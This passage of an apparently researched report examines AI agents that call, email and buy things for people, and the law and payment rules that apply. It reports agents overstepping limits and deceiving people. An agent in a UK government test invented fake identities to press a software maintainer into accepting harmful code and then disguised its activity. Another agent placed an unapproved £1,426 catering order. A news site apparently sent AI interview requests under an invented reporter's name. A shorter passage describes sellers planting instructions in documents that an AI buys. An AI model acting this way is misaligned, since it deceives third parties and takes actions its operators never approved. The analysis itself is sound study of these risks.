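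Disclosure can also make a call more useful to the business. Symes advises companies to train their staff to recognise Google's AI and give it a price, since there is no point in trying to win over a caller that is collecting quotes. Companies with their own phone agents need to adjust those too, because many ask for a name and contact details that Google's AI will not give, so the call fails. Rachel had a similar problem with a Premier Inn phone system in Lisburn. The two machines failed to understand each other, and Rachel did not get a price.

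Some of the hostility comes from agents that did not disclose that they were AI. In Brisbane, an AI "real estate assistant" called Daniel rang an ABC Radio host shortly before a live broadcast to talk about selling property. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, she took several minutes to realise that Daniel was not a person, and it did not tell her at first that it was recording. After a call like that, a person is likely to hang up on the next AI that rings, even one calling only to book a table. Developers would all lose if businesses stopped trusting phone calls, even though each gains a little from an agent that passes as human.

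The objection is also weak in principle, because recipients can refuse to talk to a machine by hanging up, and an agent that conceals what it is gets its answer by taking that choice away. This reply is strong when the recipient is doing the caller a favour, as with Rachel. It is less convincing when a company refuses to cancel a subscription, because the company owes its customer that service and may welcome an excuse to keep charging.

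American disability law offers a model for those cases. Deaf people and people with speech disabilities have long made calls through relay services, in which an operator passes messages between the two sides. Businesses open to the public must respond to these calls as they would to any other, so the operator has no need to pretend to be the customer. The FCC's 2024 proposal would similarly exempt people with disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone from some robocall rules.

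Legislators could extend the relay rule to an agent that identifies itself and the customer it represents, at least for cancellations, medical appointments and other business the customer is entitled to conduct. A pub, however, doesn't have to tell callers the price of a pint. The bartender at The Plough in Curraglass repeatedly refused to tell Rachel, and said to come in and find out.

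## The Wire by Acutus: interview requests under invented names

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, received an email from "Michael Chen", a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The name was apparently invented, as Rachel's was. Chen wanted Calvin's comments for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee.

Calvin forwarded a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies. On 24 April, the group's publication Model Republic released Johnston's article *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, which concluded that Chen was software and that Acutus almost certainly had no human reporters. Johnston is a critic of OpenAI and believes that its political allies have targeted him personally, so his claims about who paid for the site need more checking than his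 findings about its code, which anyone with a browser could reproduce.

### From an odd email to the site's code

Several things about the email seemed wrong. It gave the article's full title, although Chen was still asking for comment. The framing was loaded, and Chen offered only a written exchange and wrote from a generic address. Johnston found no Michael Chen connected with Acutus, and Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, classed the email as fully AI-generated. None of this is conclusive, because editors sometimes write headlines early and human reporters also use chatbots to draft emails.

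Johnston then ran Pangram on all 94 articles Acutus had published since its launch on 29 December 2025. It classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Pangram claims a near-zero false-positive rate, which Johnston finds credible, but the "partly" category could include human drafts polished by a chatbot.

The site's code is better evidence. Acutus sent the software for its internal editing screen to every visitor's browser along with the public pages. On that screen, someone creates a topic, fills in a field called "AI Background Context" and can add "Suggested questions for the AI interviewer to ask". One button generates a draft and another regenerates it. Interviews "submitted by the agent" will appear in a list for review, according to the list's placeholder text.

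The site's database was also open, and it recorded the automatic check of each article's style, quotations, sources and facts. The software flagged problems and someone, presumably a person, resolved them. The median time from the first resolved problem to the last was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed ten seconds later. The person may have read the article before resolving the first problem, so the whole review may have taken longer. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles while the software rated them "needs_revision", which is a clearer sign of carelessness.

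The evidence shows that AI wrote most of Acutus and that the site had software for AI interviews, but not how many interviews the software conducted or whether a person approved each email. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a "fully automated pipeline", but Johnston offered his reconstruction as a best guess, and someone still had to choose topics and press buttons on the screen he found. A person could have had a chatbot write the email and signed it as Chen. An agent is more likely, since that would explain both the written-only format and the wording in the code.

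Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he called "a production of a number of independent journalists". He linked to an article on skills-based hiring that quoted him. His post shows that a real expert answered and believed he was helping journalists, though the words Johnston quotes don't mention Chen. In *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, reports a February email from Chen about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

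### Who was behind Acutus

Acutus named no owner, editor or reporter. Johnston suspects Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, and has several reasons:

- Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them.
- Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and the site covered that state's politics surprisingly often.
- One article quoted Hynes, speaking for Novus, in praise of the state's governor.
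- The internal source list for an article on drug pricing included statements from PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group and a Novus client, although the article quoted nobody from PhRMA.

These clues are consistent with each other, but a publicist who only placed stories with Acutus would leave similar evidence. Johnston published no contract or payment record, and his article contains no reply from Hynes or Novus.

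The link to AI politics is another Novus client, the consulting firm Targeted Victory. Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC (an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not donate to candidates). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports from federal records that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife each gave it $12.5 million in 2025. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the connections to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun".

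In a reply quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, the super PAC Leading the Future then said that it had not known of the platform and did not use it. It said that a third-party vendor apparently had, and that it had ended the engagement. It didn't name the vendor or identify any articles. So a contractor to the super PAC probably used Acutus, but nobody has shown that the super PAC ordered this or that Novus owned the site.

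OpenAI's involvement is much more doubtful. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future, and that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. It also opposes astroturfing, or disguising a sponsored campaign as independent opinion. A spokesman for Leading the Future denied that the super PAC or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

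Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's affiliate Build American AI, had given a different account. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he wrote in a text message in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". He may have been counting the Brockmans' donation as OpenAI's. Even if OpenAI was a funder, that would not show that anyone there had heard of Acutus.

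### Four ways to deceive a source

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that Acutus attracted almost no traffic and has published nothing new since the exposé. Because the site had so few readers, it mostly wronged the people who answered its emails. People who answer such emails can be deceived in four ways, and each affects a different decision.

**The sender does not say that it is an AI.** People who know that software is asking may still reply, as dozens of academics did to ColonistOne, but they will be more careful about what they confide. Acutus said it had asked the clients of a consulting firm run by John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, whether they would keep working with him. It then reported that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer did. If an agent conducted that exchange, the client was confiding in a program that passed the client's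 answers to another program to draft the article. A client who knew this would probably have declined to comment.

**The reporter is invented.** A source can use a reporter's name to look up earlier work and to know whom to hold responsible for a misquotation. Michael Chen had no earlier work and could not be held responsible. If Fuller had known that Chen was invented, he could have asked who owned the site and insisted on seeing his quotations before publication. The lack of an accountable person may also explain a complaint from a reader, who commented on Johnston's article that Acutus never corrected the errors the reader had pointed out in its piece on PauseAI.

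**The sender uses a real person's name.** There is no evidence that Acutus did this. Many people are called Michael Chen, but the email did not claim any particular one's career. If it had come in the name of a reporter whose coverage of Tennessee politics Calvin already trusted, he might have answered without checking anything. If he had suspected the truth, he would have phoned her. She would have been a second victim, because her sources would blame her for whatever appeared. Acutus may have done something milder to the people it quoted, since many of its quotations seem to come from other websites and readers could think these people had agreed to speak to Acutus.

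**The stated purpose is false.** Chen told Calvin that he was writing a news story. Johnston judged that more than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy. Leading the Future, whose vendor used the site, campaigns against state regulation of AI. If the Tennessee story was part of that campaign, Chen was asking Calvin to supply material to his opponents. Had Calvin known, he would have refused or sent a statement that a hostile editor could not easily distort. The article quoting Fuller appeared eight days before a bill on skills-based hiring went to the floor of the House of Representatives. The timing may be a coincidence, but a professor who gladly explains his research to journalists may not want to help a lobbying campaign.

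Of the four, the false purpose probably mattered most to Calvin, and telling him about the AI would not have corrected it. An email that began "I am an AI reporter for Acutus" would still have concealed who wanted the article. A human publicist could have told the same lie. Asking the questions about Sherman under Chen's name would also have been pretexting (see the section on records).

### What journalism codes require

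Reporters have long had rules about misrepresentation. The Associated Press (AP) tells its journalists not to misrepresent themselves to get a story and to identify themselves as AP journalists when requesting an interview. The Society of Professional Journalists, the main American professional body, accepts undercover methods only when open ones will not produce information vital to the public. Its code also asks journalists to disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest, keep news distinct from advertising and correct mistakes promptly. The Editors' Code, which most large British newspapers follow, has a similar public-interest test for subterfuge and extends it to deception through agents or intermediaries, wording that was meant for people but also fits software well.

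Acutus could not have passed any of these tests. Giving opinions on AI bills is part of Calvin's job, so an open request from a named person would very likely have worked. If Hynes's firm ran the site, quoting him as an expert would also have required a disclosure.

In a file published for AI systems, Acutus claims that its reporting follows "AP Style and a strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". AP style is mainly a set of conventions for wording, spelling and punctuation. Under AP's 2023 guidance on generative AI, staff should treat any output from these tools as unvetted source material.

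Journalism codes bind people who have a reputation or a job to lose. An editor can dismiss a reporter who lies to a source, and the British press regulator can order its members to publish a correction, but whoever runs an anonymous site with no staff can ignore both.

### What the FTC impersonation rule reaches

The disclosure duties covered in the section on telephone calls would not have helped Calvin either, since the EU's duty did not yet apply in April and the American rules concern calls. A more promising American law is the Federal Trade Commission's rule on impersonating governments and businesses, in force since April 2024. It prohibits falsely posing as a business, a government body or an officer of either, and falsely claiming their affiliation or endorsement. "Business" includes non-profits, and "officer" includes ordinary employees. The falsehood must be material, meaning likely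 to affect what the recipient does, and the conduct must be in or affect commerce. The rule applies to interview requests roughly as follows:

| What the email does | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Does not mention that an AI sent it | No |
| Invents a reporter for the sender's own site | Probably not, because it poses as no other business |
| Invents a reporter for an existing newspaper | Yes, if the commerce requirement is met |
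| Uses the name of a newspaper's actual reporter | Yes, on the same condition |
| Uses the name of a private individual | No |
| Gives a false purpose | Not for that reason alone |

In 2024 the FTC proposed to extend its impersonation rule to cover individuals, and to hold companies liable if they supply tools that they know or have reason to know someone will use for unlawful impersonation. The second change could affect developers of voice and email agents. The FTC had adopted neither change by the end of 2025.

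The rule therefore does not cover most of what Acutus apparently did. The FTC can also act against deceptive commercial practices generally, and articles that a client secretly paid for might qualify. But Calvin was not buying anything, and American courts give political speech strong protection. Only the FTC enforces the rule, so he could not sue under it himself. The rule's main attraction is its penalty, which can exceed $50,000 per violation.

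### An agent that invented people without being asked

Someone at Acutus presumably chose the name Michael Chen for its interviewer. Three months after Johnston's article, an agent in Britain invented several people without being asked to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used a cybersecurity exercise to measure what agents could do. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

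In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers and programmers who maintain the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. It also messaged other people directly. When someone publicly questioned the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

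Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure does not measure how often agents deceive people, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and some deceived nobody. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

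Even so, the result is more troubling than the AI Village's false claims about Heifer. Those claims grew out of a misread refusal, but it is hard to explain several invented people as a misreading. AISI writes that it never instructed the agent to deceive and that the deception emerged as the agent pursued the task.

### Who is to blame

Most of the blame at Acutus belongs to the operator, whoever that is. Encode and PauseAI both heard from the same Michael Chen, which suggests that the name was a fixed setting rather than something the model made up for one email. A person also had to publish the site's claims about independent reporting. Even if the model chose the name, an operator who let it keep writing as Chen accepted the deception, by the same reasoning that applied to Parnell and ColonistOne's emails.

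The vendor that used Acutus shares the blame if it knew how the site worked. How much blame Leading the Future deserves depends on whether its denial is true. A client that pays for persuasion without asking how its contractors produce it is careless, but ordering a fake reporter is worse. Transformer reports, however, that Build American AI gave a similar explanation in June, when it admitted an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts on X. Two such episodes in one network suggest its leaders supervised contractors poorly.

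The model's developer is harder to blame. Nobody has established which model Acutus used, and Johnston suggests that it may have been OpenAI's but offers no evidence. Also, a model asked to draft an interview email signed "Michael Chen" usually can't tell whether Michael Chen exists. It could refuse to write under any human name, but then it couldn't help real reporters write emails under their own names.

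Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagree about the AISI case. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, blames the people who equipped the agents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told the magazine. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures their decisions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, attributes more of the problem to the models. Agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods that their operators had not authorised, and he points out that the companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent this and still can't.

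Mitchell's account fits the runs with faulty instructions, but it fits less well with those in which the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended and went outside it anyway. Asking an agent to break into a simulated network also doesn't obviously mean asking it to deceive a stranger. The developers bear some responsibility for that deception because they trained the models. Their replies to the magazine hardly address this responsibility. OpenAI's spokesperson stressed that the tests did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic's called for shared standards for test environments.

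AISI's own mistakes were more basic. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because with earlier models it was not clear that this was necessary. Sage had made a similar mistake when it assumed its agents' wrong email addresses would protect strangers. Nobody was watching AISI's runs live either, and it noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the lack of monitoring the common failure in this and several similar incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn agrees that monitoring should have been running from the start, but considers the experiment itself reasonable practice.

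The two operators also responded differently afterwards. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to notify the users the agent had contacted. It also published an account of its failings. The people behind Acutus have not identified themselves, so Fuller cannot ask them what happened to his answers.

Whether deception is designed or chosen by the agent matters most for prevention. If AISI's agent had needed a person's approval before contacting anyone, the reviewer would have had every reason to stop it. At Acutus, the reviewer would have worked for the operator that wanted a fake reporter. Only someone outside could object, and Calvin did so because the email looked odd, so a better-written one might have led to an interview.

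## Paying for sources: x402 and an unapproved catering order

Acutus got Joseph Fuller's opinions for free by misleading him about who was asking. An agent can also buy material, which raises fewer problems of consent because the seller has chosen to sell it. The risk then falls mainly on the operator, whose money the agent is spending.

x402, the pay-per-request protocol from the first section, suits very small purchases of this kind. In the 1990s the web's designers set aside the status code that gives it its name, but nobody standardised the code for common use, as IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft internet standard, points out. According to API Evangelist's *x402*, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released the protocol on 6 May 2025 and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation. A buyer needs no account with the seller.

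### Buying one document

The x402 specification uses the example of a server that sells "premium market data" for one cent. The purchase works as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent asks the server for the data, as a browser would ask for a page.
2. **Price.** The server replies that payment is required. Its message gives the amount, the seller's wallet address, a 60-second limit for paying and the currency, which here is USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar.
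3. **Signed payment.** The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation that names the payer, the payee and the exact amount. It is valid for 65 seconds and contains a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. **Settlement.** The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, the balance and the terms and then transfers the money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
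5. **Delivery.** The server returns the data with a receipt that identifies the transfer.

No person has to act between the first step and the last. The specification puts "client-side budget management" out of scope, so the operator's own software has to provide any spending limit or approval step.

The seller cannot take more than the signed amount, which is an advantage over giving out a card number. But the receipt proves only that the payment was made, so the buyer may still have received the wrong document or none at all. The facilitator's standard functions include checking and settling a payment but not reversing one. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) adds that the buyer cannot verify whether the facilitator has done its job correctly.

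### Cards and signed mandates

Card fees rule out one-cent sales. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard American online rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents per transaction, so the fee on a five-cent document would be about six times its price.

Cards work well enough for larger purchases, but a stored card doesn't limit an agent to what its user intended. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a reporter asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen and had them delivered, charging his credit card $31.43. In New Zealand, Amanda Williamson of Deloitte asked an agent to order a pavlova. According to Fonseka's *AI agents are coming, and one already tried to buy pavlova ingredients*, it instead filled a shopping basket with the ingredients and tried to charge an old card of hers.

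Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to tie a payment to what the user asked for. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two linked mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Each has an open form, which sets conditions, and a closed form, which authorises one finalised purchase.

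Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and will be asleep when they go on sale. The agent first repeats back its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check, which creates the open mandate. When the agent finds tickets that meet the conditions, it closes the mandate and pays. A merchant who is unsure whether its goods match can require the user to return and confirm. Many articles still use AP2's earlier terms, which were Cart Mandate when the user is present and Intent Mandate when the user is absent.

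| | x402 wallet | Stored card | AP2 mandate, user absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent supplies | A signature for one exact transfer | Card details or a substitute number | Signed conditions, then a mandate for the final purchase |
| What limits spending | The wallet's balance and the operator's software | The card's limit and the agent's settings | The conditions the user signed |
| What the record can prove | The wallet authorised this amount | The card issuer approved the charge | What the user agreed to and what the agent bought |
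| How to undo a payment | The seller has to send the money back | A card dispute | Depends on the payment method |

The arrangements can overlap. AP2's developers publish sample code in which an agent with a mandate pays through x402.

AP2 supplies evidence but does not determine who pays for a mistake. Its documentation says only that it will help payment networks work that out. Wagman points out that a signature proves what the user authorised but not that the agent understood it or acted in the user's interest. She would have mandates record the user's priorities, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", as well as prices. That would help with the concert tickets, but less with a research task, where the user often does not know what is for sale until the agent has found it.

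A retailer may also be unable to tell which agent placed an order, even if it recognises the company that provides the agent (Fortune, 2026). An operator running ten agents could then struggle to match a disputed purchase to the instructions behind it.

### How much agents have bought through x402

*Hardening x402* (2026) repeats an estimate that x402 was handling $600 million a year in early 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found far less in the ledger of Base, the main blockchain for x402. It counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, or about $58 million a year. A looser count on a second blockchain, Solana, added $9 million.

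Most of these payments were not purchases from an independent seller. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop, and in another 64% both wallets belonged to one linked group. Operators had a reason to inflate the number of payments, because services with more payments ranked higher in public lists, and they could do so almost for free because facilitators covered the ledger's transaction fees. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue. Ling and colleagues could not identify many of the recipients, so independent trade could have been as high as $20.3 million, which is still less than half the headline value.

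Sellers also earned little. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to 811 wallets, and 249 of those had ever earned at least $10. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), whose figures run to March 2026, tracked one version of x402 on one blockchain and found 240,098 transfers that month, worth $326 in total.

None of these studies separates research agents from other buyers, and the ledger is little help. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment on the ledger looks like any other authorised USDC transfer of the same type. The ledger also doesn't record the request for a document. There is good evidence that agents can buy research material this way, but very little evidence that they buy much of it.

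### Why information is harder to buy than eggs

A buyer cannot judge a document before reading it, and after reading it no longer needs to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. People get around it with sample pages, reviews and the publisher's reputation. An x402 seller has to supply only a web address and may add a description and a file type. There is no standard field for the age of the data, the method behind it or a sample. The catalogue does not narrow the choice much either, since two wallet addresses account for 77% of its Base listings.

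Agents also seem to be poor at comparing sellers. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025), a summary the OECD labels as AI-generated, reports that shopping agents Microsoft tested in a simulated marketplace fell for scams and failed at basic comparison shopping. Bad information can be harder to spot than a bad purchase of eggs, because an agent that buys a report with invented prices may pass them on without anyone noticing. A refund would not correct any decision the operator had based on those prices.

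One source also leads to another. The clinic report may cite an insurer's database that charges $15 a search, and the database may use treatment codes that a third company sells. Each purchase looks sensible given the last one. A person would probably stop at some point and ask whether the answer was still worth the total price, but an agent may keep buying. Sellers can exploit this by splitting one table into hundreds of separately priced rows.

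A dishonest seller can also plant instructions in the material it sells, because models do not reliably distinguish text they should read from commands they should follow. The seller could add a line to a report saying that any AI reading it also needs the regional supplement to complete its task. An agent that can send email might carry out a planted instruction that has nothing to do with shopping. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* shows that manipulation can begin before any payment, when a hostile seller distorts the search results an agent uses to find sellers.

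An agent's purchases can reveal what its operator is investigating. *Hardening x402* reports that the address of the material, its description and the stated reason for the payment are all sent as plain text to the seller's payment server and the facilitator. If a journalist's agent buys six court filings about one company, both can see which company it is.

Paying for a document does not necessarily give the buyer the right to copy or share it. A licence might allow one named person to read a market report and forbid the buyer to store it, pass it to another company or publish extracts. An agent could break all three conditions in a few minutes by saving the text in its record, sending the record to the company that runs the model and quoting the report in its answer. x402 has no standard field for a licence. A seller could put one in the description or in an optional extension, but nothing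 obliges the agent to show it to the operator.

American courts have enforced such terms in cases that resemble this one. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online. An appeals court held him to the licence that came in the box, even though copyright did not protect the listings. He could have returned the product after reading the terms, though, which an x402 buyer usually cannot do. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company's software collected contact details from a database every day, and the terms of use appeared only after each query. The court ruled that the terms bound the company because it kept querying the database after learning of them. An operator could plausibly argue that it had no notice of the terms on its first purchase, but it would struggle to make that argument by its four-hundredth.

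Copyright applies even where no contract does, though some laws give researchers more freedom. British law, for example, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract cannot remove that right. The researcher may not share the copy, and the exception would not help an agent working for a business.

### 400 purchases at five cents

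Suppose an operator gives an agent $20 for a research task and limits it to $2 per item. A seller offers clinic prices at five cents per clinic, and the agent buys prices for 400 clinics.

400 × $0.05 = $20

Each purchase costs one-fortieth of the limit, so the software approves all 400, and the agent spends the whole budget without breaking either rule. At three seconds per purchase, this would take 20 minutes.

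The operator may have expected about ten purchases, since $20 divided by $2 is ten. But the $2 limit only blocks expensive items, so the agent can keep buying cheap ones until the money runs out. A pause after every $5 would have first stopped the agent at 100 purchases, and a maximum of 30 purchases would have kept the bill to $1.50. Neither rule suits every job. If the operator wanted one price from each of 400 clinics, the agent spent the money well, and a maximum of 30 would have left out 370 of them.

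A mandate with the same two limits would not have helped, because it would have recorded 400 authorised purchases and strengthened the seller's position in a dispute. Card fees would have prevented the problem, though they aren't designed to, because at Stripe's rate the seller would have paid about $120 in fees to collect $20.

### The catering order in Manchester

In March 2026 an AI agent called Gaskell emailed a reporter at Semafor about a technology event in Manchester. Seven agents, including Gaskell, were organising the event, and three people oversaw them. Gaskell ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and used a model from Anthropic. It told the reporter that another agent on the team had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and had then lost its access to email.

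Gaskell is the only source for the order, and the AI Village showed that agents' accounts of their own work can be unreliable. But the reporter had asked for the raw logs of Gaskell's actions, and Gaskell also gave the names of journalists and some of its emails with them, after first calling its media list confidential. Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, told Semafor that he was still experimenting and that the agents could not tell public conversations from private ones. The article does not quote him disputing the order.

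The event went ahead on 1 April at a Motel One hotel. The organisers' page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), advertises free entry, an evening of talks and a raffle, but does not mention catering. Neither source reports whether the caterer accepted the order, delivered any food or received any money.

The other agent's punishment suggests that it ordered by email. If so, it needed no card or wallet, because a caterer can take an order and send the invoice later. Every payment safeguard described so far would have missed the order, so an operator who wants to control an agent's spending also has to control what it can agree to pay for.

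### When an agent's order binds its operator under English law

The caterer could claim the price only if the order had become a contract. An emailed order is usually an offer, which the operator can withdraw until the caterer accepts it. English law judges both sides by how their words would appear to a reasonable person, so an operator's private belief that nobody had ordered anything would not by itself prevent a contract.

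The harder question is whether the order counts as the operator's. A court could answer it in two ways.

A court could treat the software as a tool, like a fax machine or an online order form. A message from the operator's account would then count as the operator's message, and internal approval rules wouldn't matter unless the caterer knew about them. This is probably the more likely approach, since software cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

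Alternatively, a court could borrow the rules for human agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) discusses a user who tells an agent only "I want some pizza". English courts might ask what a reasonable person in the user's position would have expected, including whether the agent would spend $50 without checking. Under that test, an agent told to organise an event might have implied authority to ask caterers for quotes. Its authority to commit £1,426 is more doubtful, particularly if the operator had required approval.

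An order can bind the operator even if the agent had no real authority to place it, under the doctrine of apparent authority. This applies when the operator's own words or conduct lead the other side to believe that the agent has permission, and the other side relies on that belief. An agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have permission. The organisers' page describes the meetup as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell", and ordering food is a normal part of organising a meetup. If Gaskell had placed the order, a caterer who had read that page would have a good argument that the operator was bound. The argument is weaker if the order came from an agent the page does not name, and it fails if the caterer never saw the page.

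Disclosure could matter here too. If the email stated that it came from an AI, a careful caterer might have phoned to check before buying ingredients. The operator would still be unwise to rely on this, since it gave the agent the mailbox.

Removing the agent's email access prevents further orders but does not cancel one already sent, so someone had to tell the caterer. If the organisers knew about the order, said nothing and then served the food, they would have accepted it by conduct, whatever they had originally authorised. If they cancelled in time, they might have owed much less than £1,426, because the caterer could claim only its actual loss and would have to take reasonable steps to reduce it.

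If the order does not bind the operator, the caterer has less recourse than if a human agent had placed it. English law lets the other party sue a human agent who falsely claims authority. Software cannot be sued, so the caterer would have to show that one of the people behind it had done something wrong.

### Mistakes and the right to cancel

An operator cannot normally get out of a contract just because its agent made a bad decision. The English law of mistake helps the operator mainly when the other side knew, or perhaps should have known, that the operator did not intend the terms. A caterer would probably suspect a mistake in an order of 5,000 sandwiches for a hotel meeting room, but £1,426 is an ordinary bill for an evening event.

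In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price of a cryptocurrency. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended, because the program could do only what he had written, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. English judges may find this reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. The reasoning also fits a language model less well, because no programmer writes the specific rule that leads an agent to order lunch.

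British consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not catering for a fixed date. They also lose the right to cancel digital content once delivery has begun, if they expressly agreed to that delivery and acknowledged that they would lose the right. The basic x402 exchange has no step for that acknowledgement. A consumer whose agent bought a report from a British business might therefore still be able to cancel, though few people would seek a refund of five cents.

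### The American rule on contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Under Section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. An x402 purchase fits the first case, and an agent's email to a human caterer can fit the second.

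Section 14 removes only the objection that no person agreed to this particular purchase. The caterer still has to show that the parties had agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their emails, and that the order was the operator's act. New York has its own statute, and federal law also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if their actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

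Section 10 of the Act, which covers errors, is much less useful to operators than it first appears. It lets an individual undo a mistake made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the deal. This protects a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's order system. An operator whose own agent orders too much food has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which in America, as in England, seldom excuses people from their own misjudgements.

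### Who bears the loss under payment rules

A binding contract and an authorised payment are separate matters. A card issuer may have to refund a charge even though the merchant still has a claim against the customer, and a bank may refuse a refund even though the customer never owed the merchant anything. The table applies the American rules, as described in a legal analysis on Mondaq, to an agent that uses its operator's real credentials but buys the wrong thing.

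| How the agent paid | The main rule | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card or bank account | A consumer who gave the agent credentials is presumed to have authorised its payments | The consumer |
| Consumer credit card | Actual, implied or apparent authority is enough | The consumer, or the merchant if a dispute over the goods succeeds |
| Business bank transfer | The order binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith | The business |
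| x402 | No card dispute procedure | The operator |
| No payment yet, only an invoice | Ordinary contract law | The operator if the order was binding, otherwise the seller |

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, once a debit card user has given someone access to an account, that person's payments count as authorised even if they go beyond the user's instructions. This remains true until the user tells the bank, not just the agent, that the permission has ended. The rule refers to giving access to a "person", so a consumer might argue that it does not cover software, but Mondaq treats human and AI helpers alike.

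Regulation Z gives credit card users more protection. It limits their liability for unauthorised charges to $50, and they usually owe nothing when someone has used only the card number online. The reporter whose agent bought the $31 eggs could argue that he had only asked it to search. The issuer could reply that he gave the agent apparent authority by letting it use a site with his card on file. Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, but the reporter would find that harder to use because the eggs were delivered.

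Card networks add their own rules. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it and keep records. A company that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. Visa and Mastercard also require most issuers to promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised charges, but that promise depends on the same disputed word, "unauthorised". A guarantee would reliably protect the egg buyer only if it expressly covered purchases that an agent was able to make but should not have made.

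In Britain, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly responsible for a seller's breach of contract when the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A £1,426 catering bill is within that range, but the section would help only if the caterer failed to deliver what the agent had ordered. According to TechRound, a study by The Payments Association, a British trade body, describes liability for agents' purchases as unresolved. In the study, 58% of British online merchants believed that agents had already bought from them. Merchants often cannot tell an agent from a person, so the figure is a better measure of what they suspect than of how many have sold to agents.

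### The consumer's, the merchant's and the bank's case

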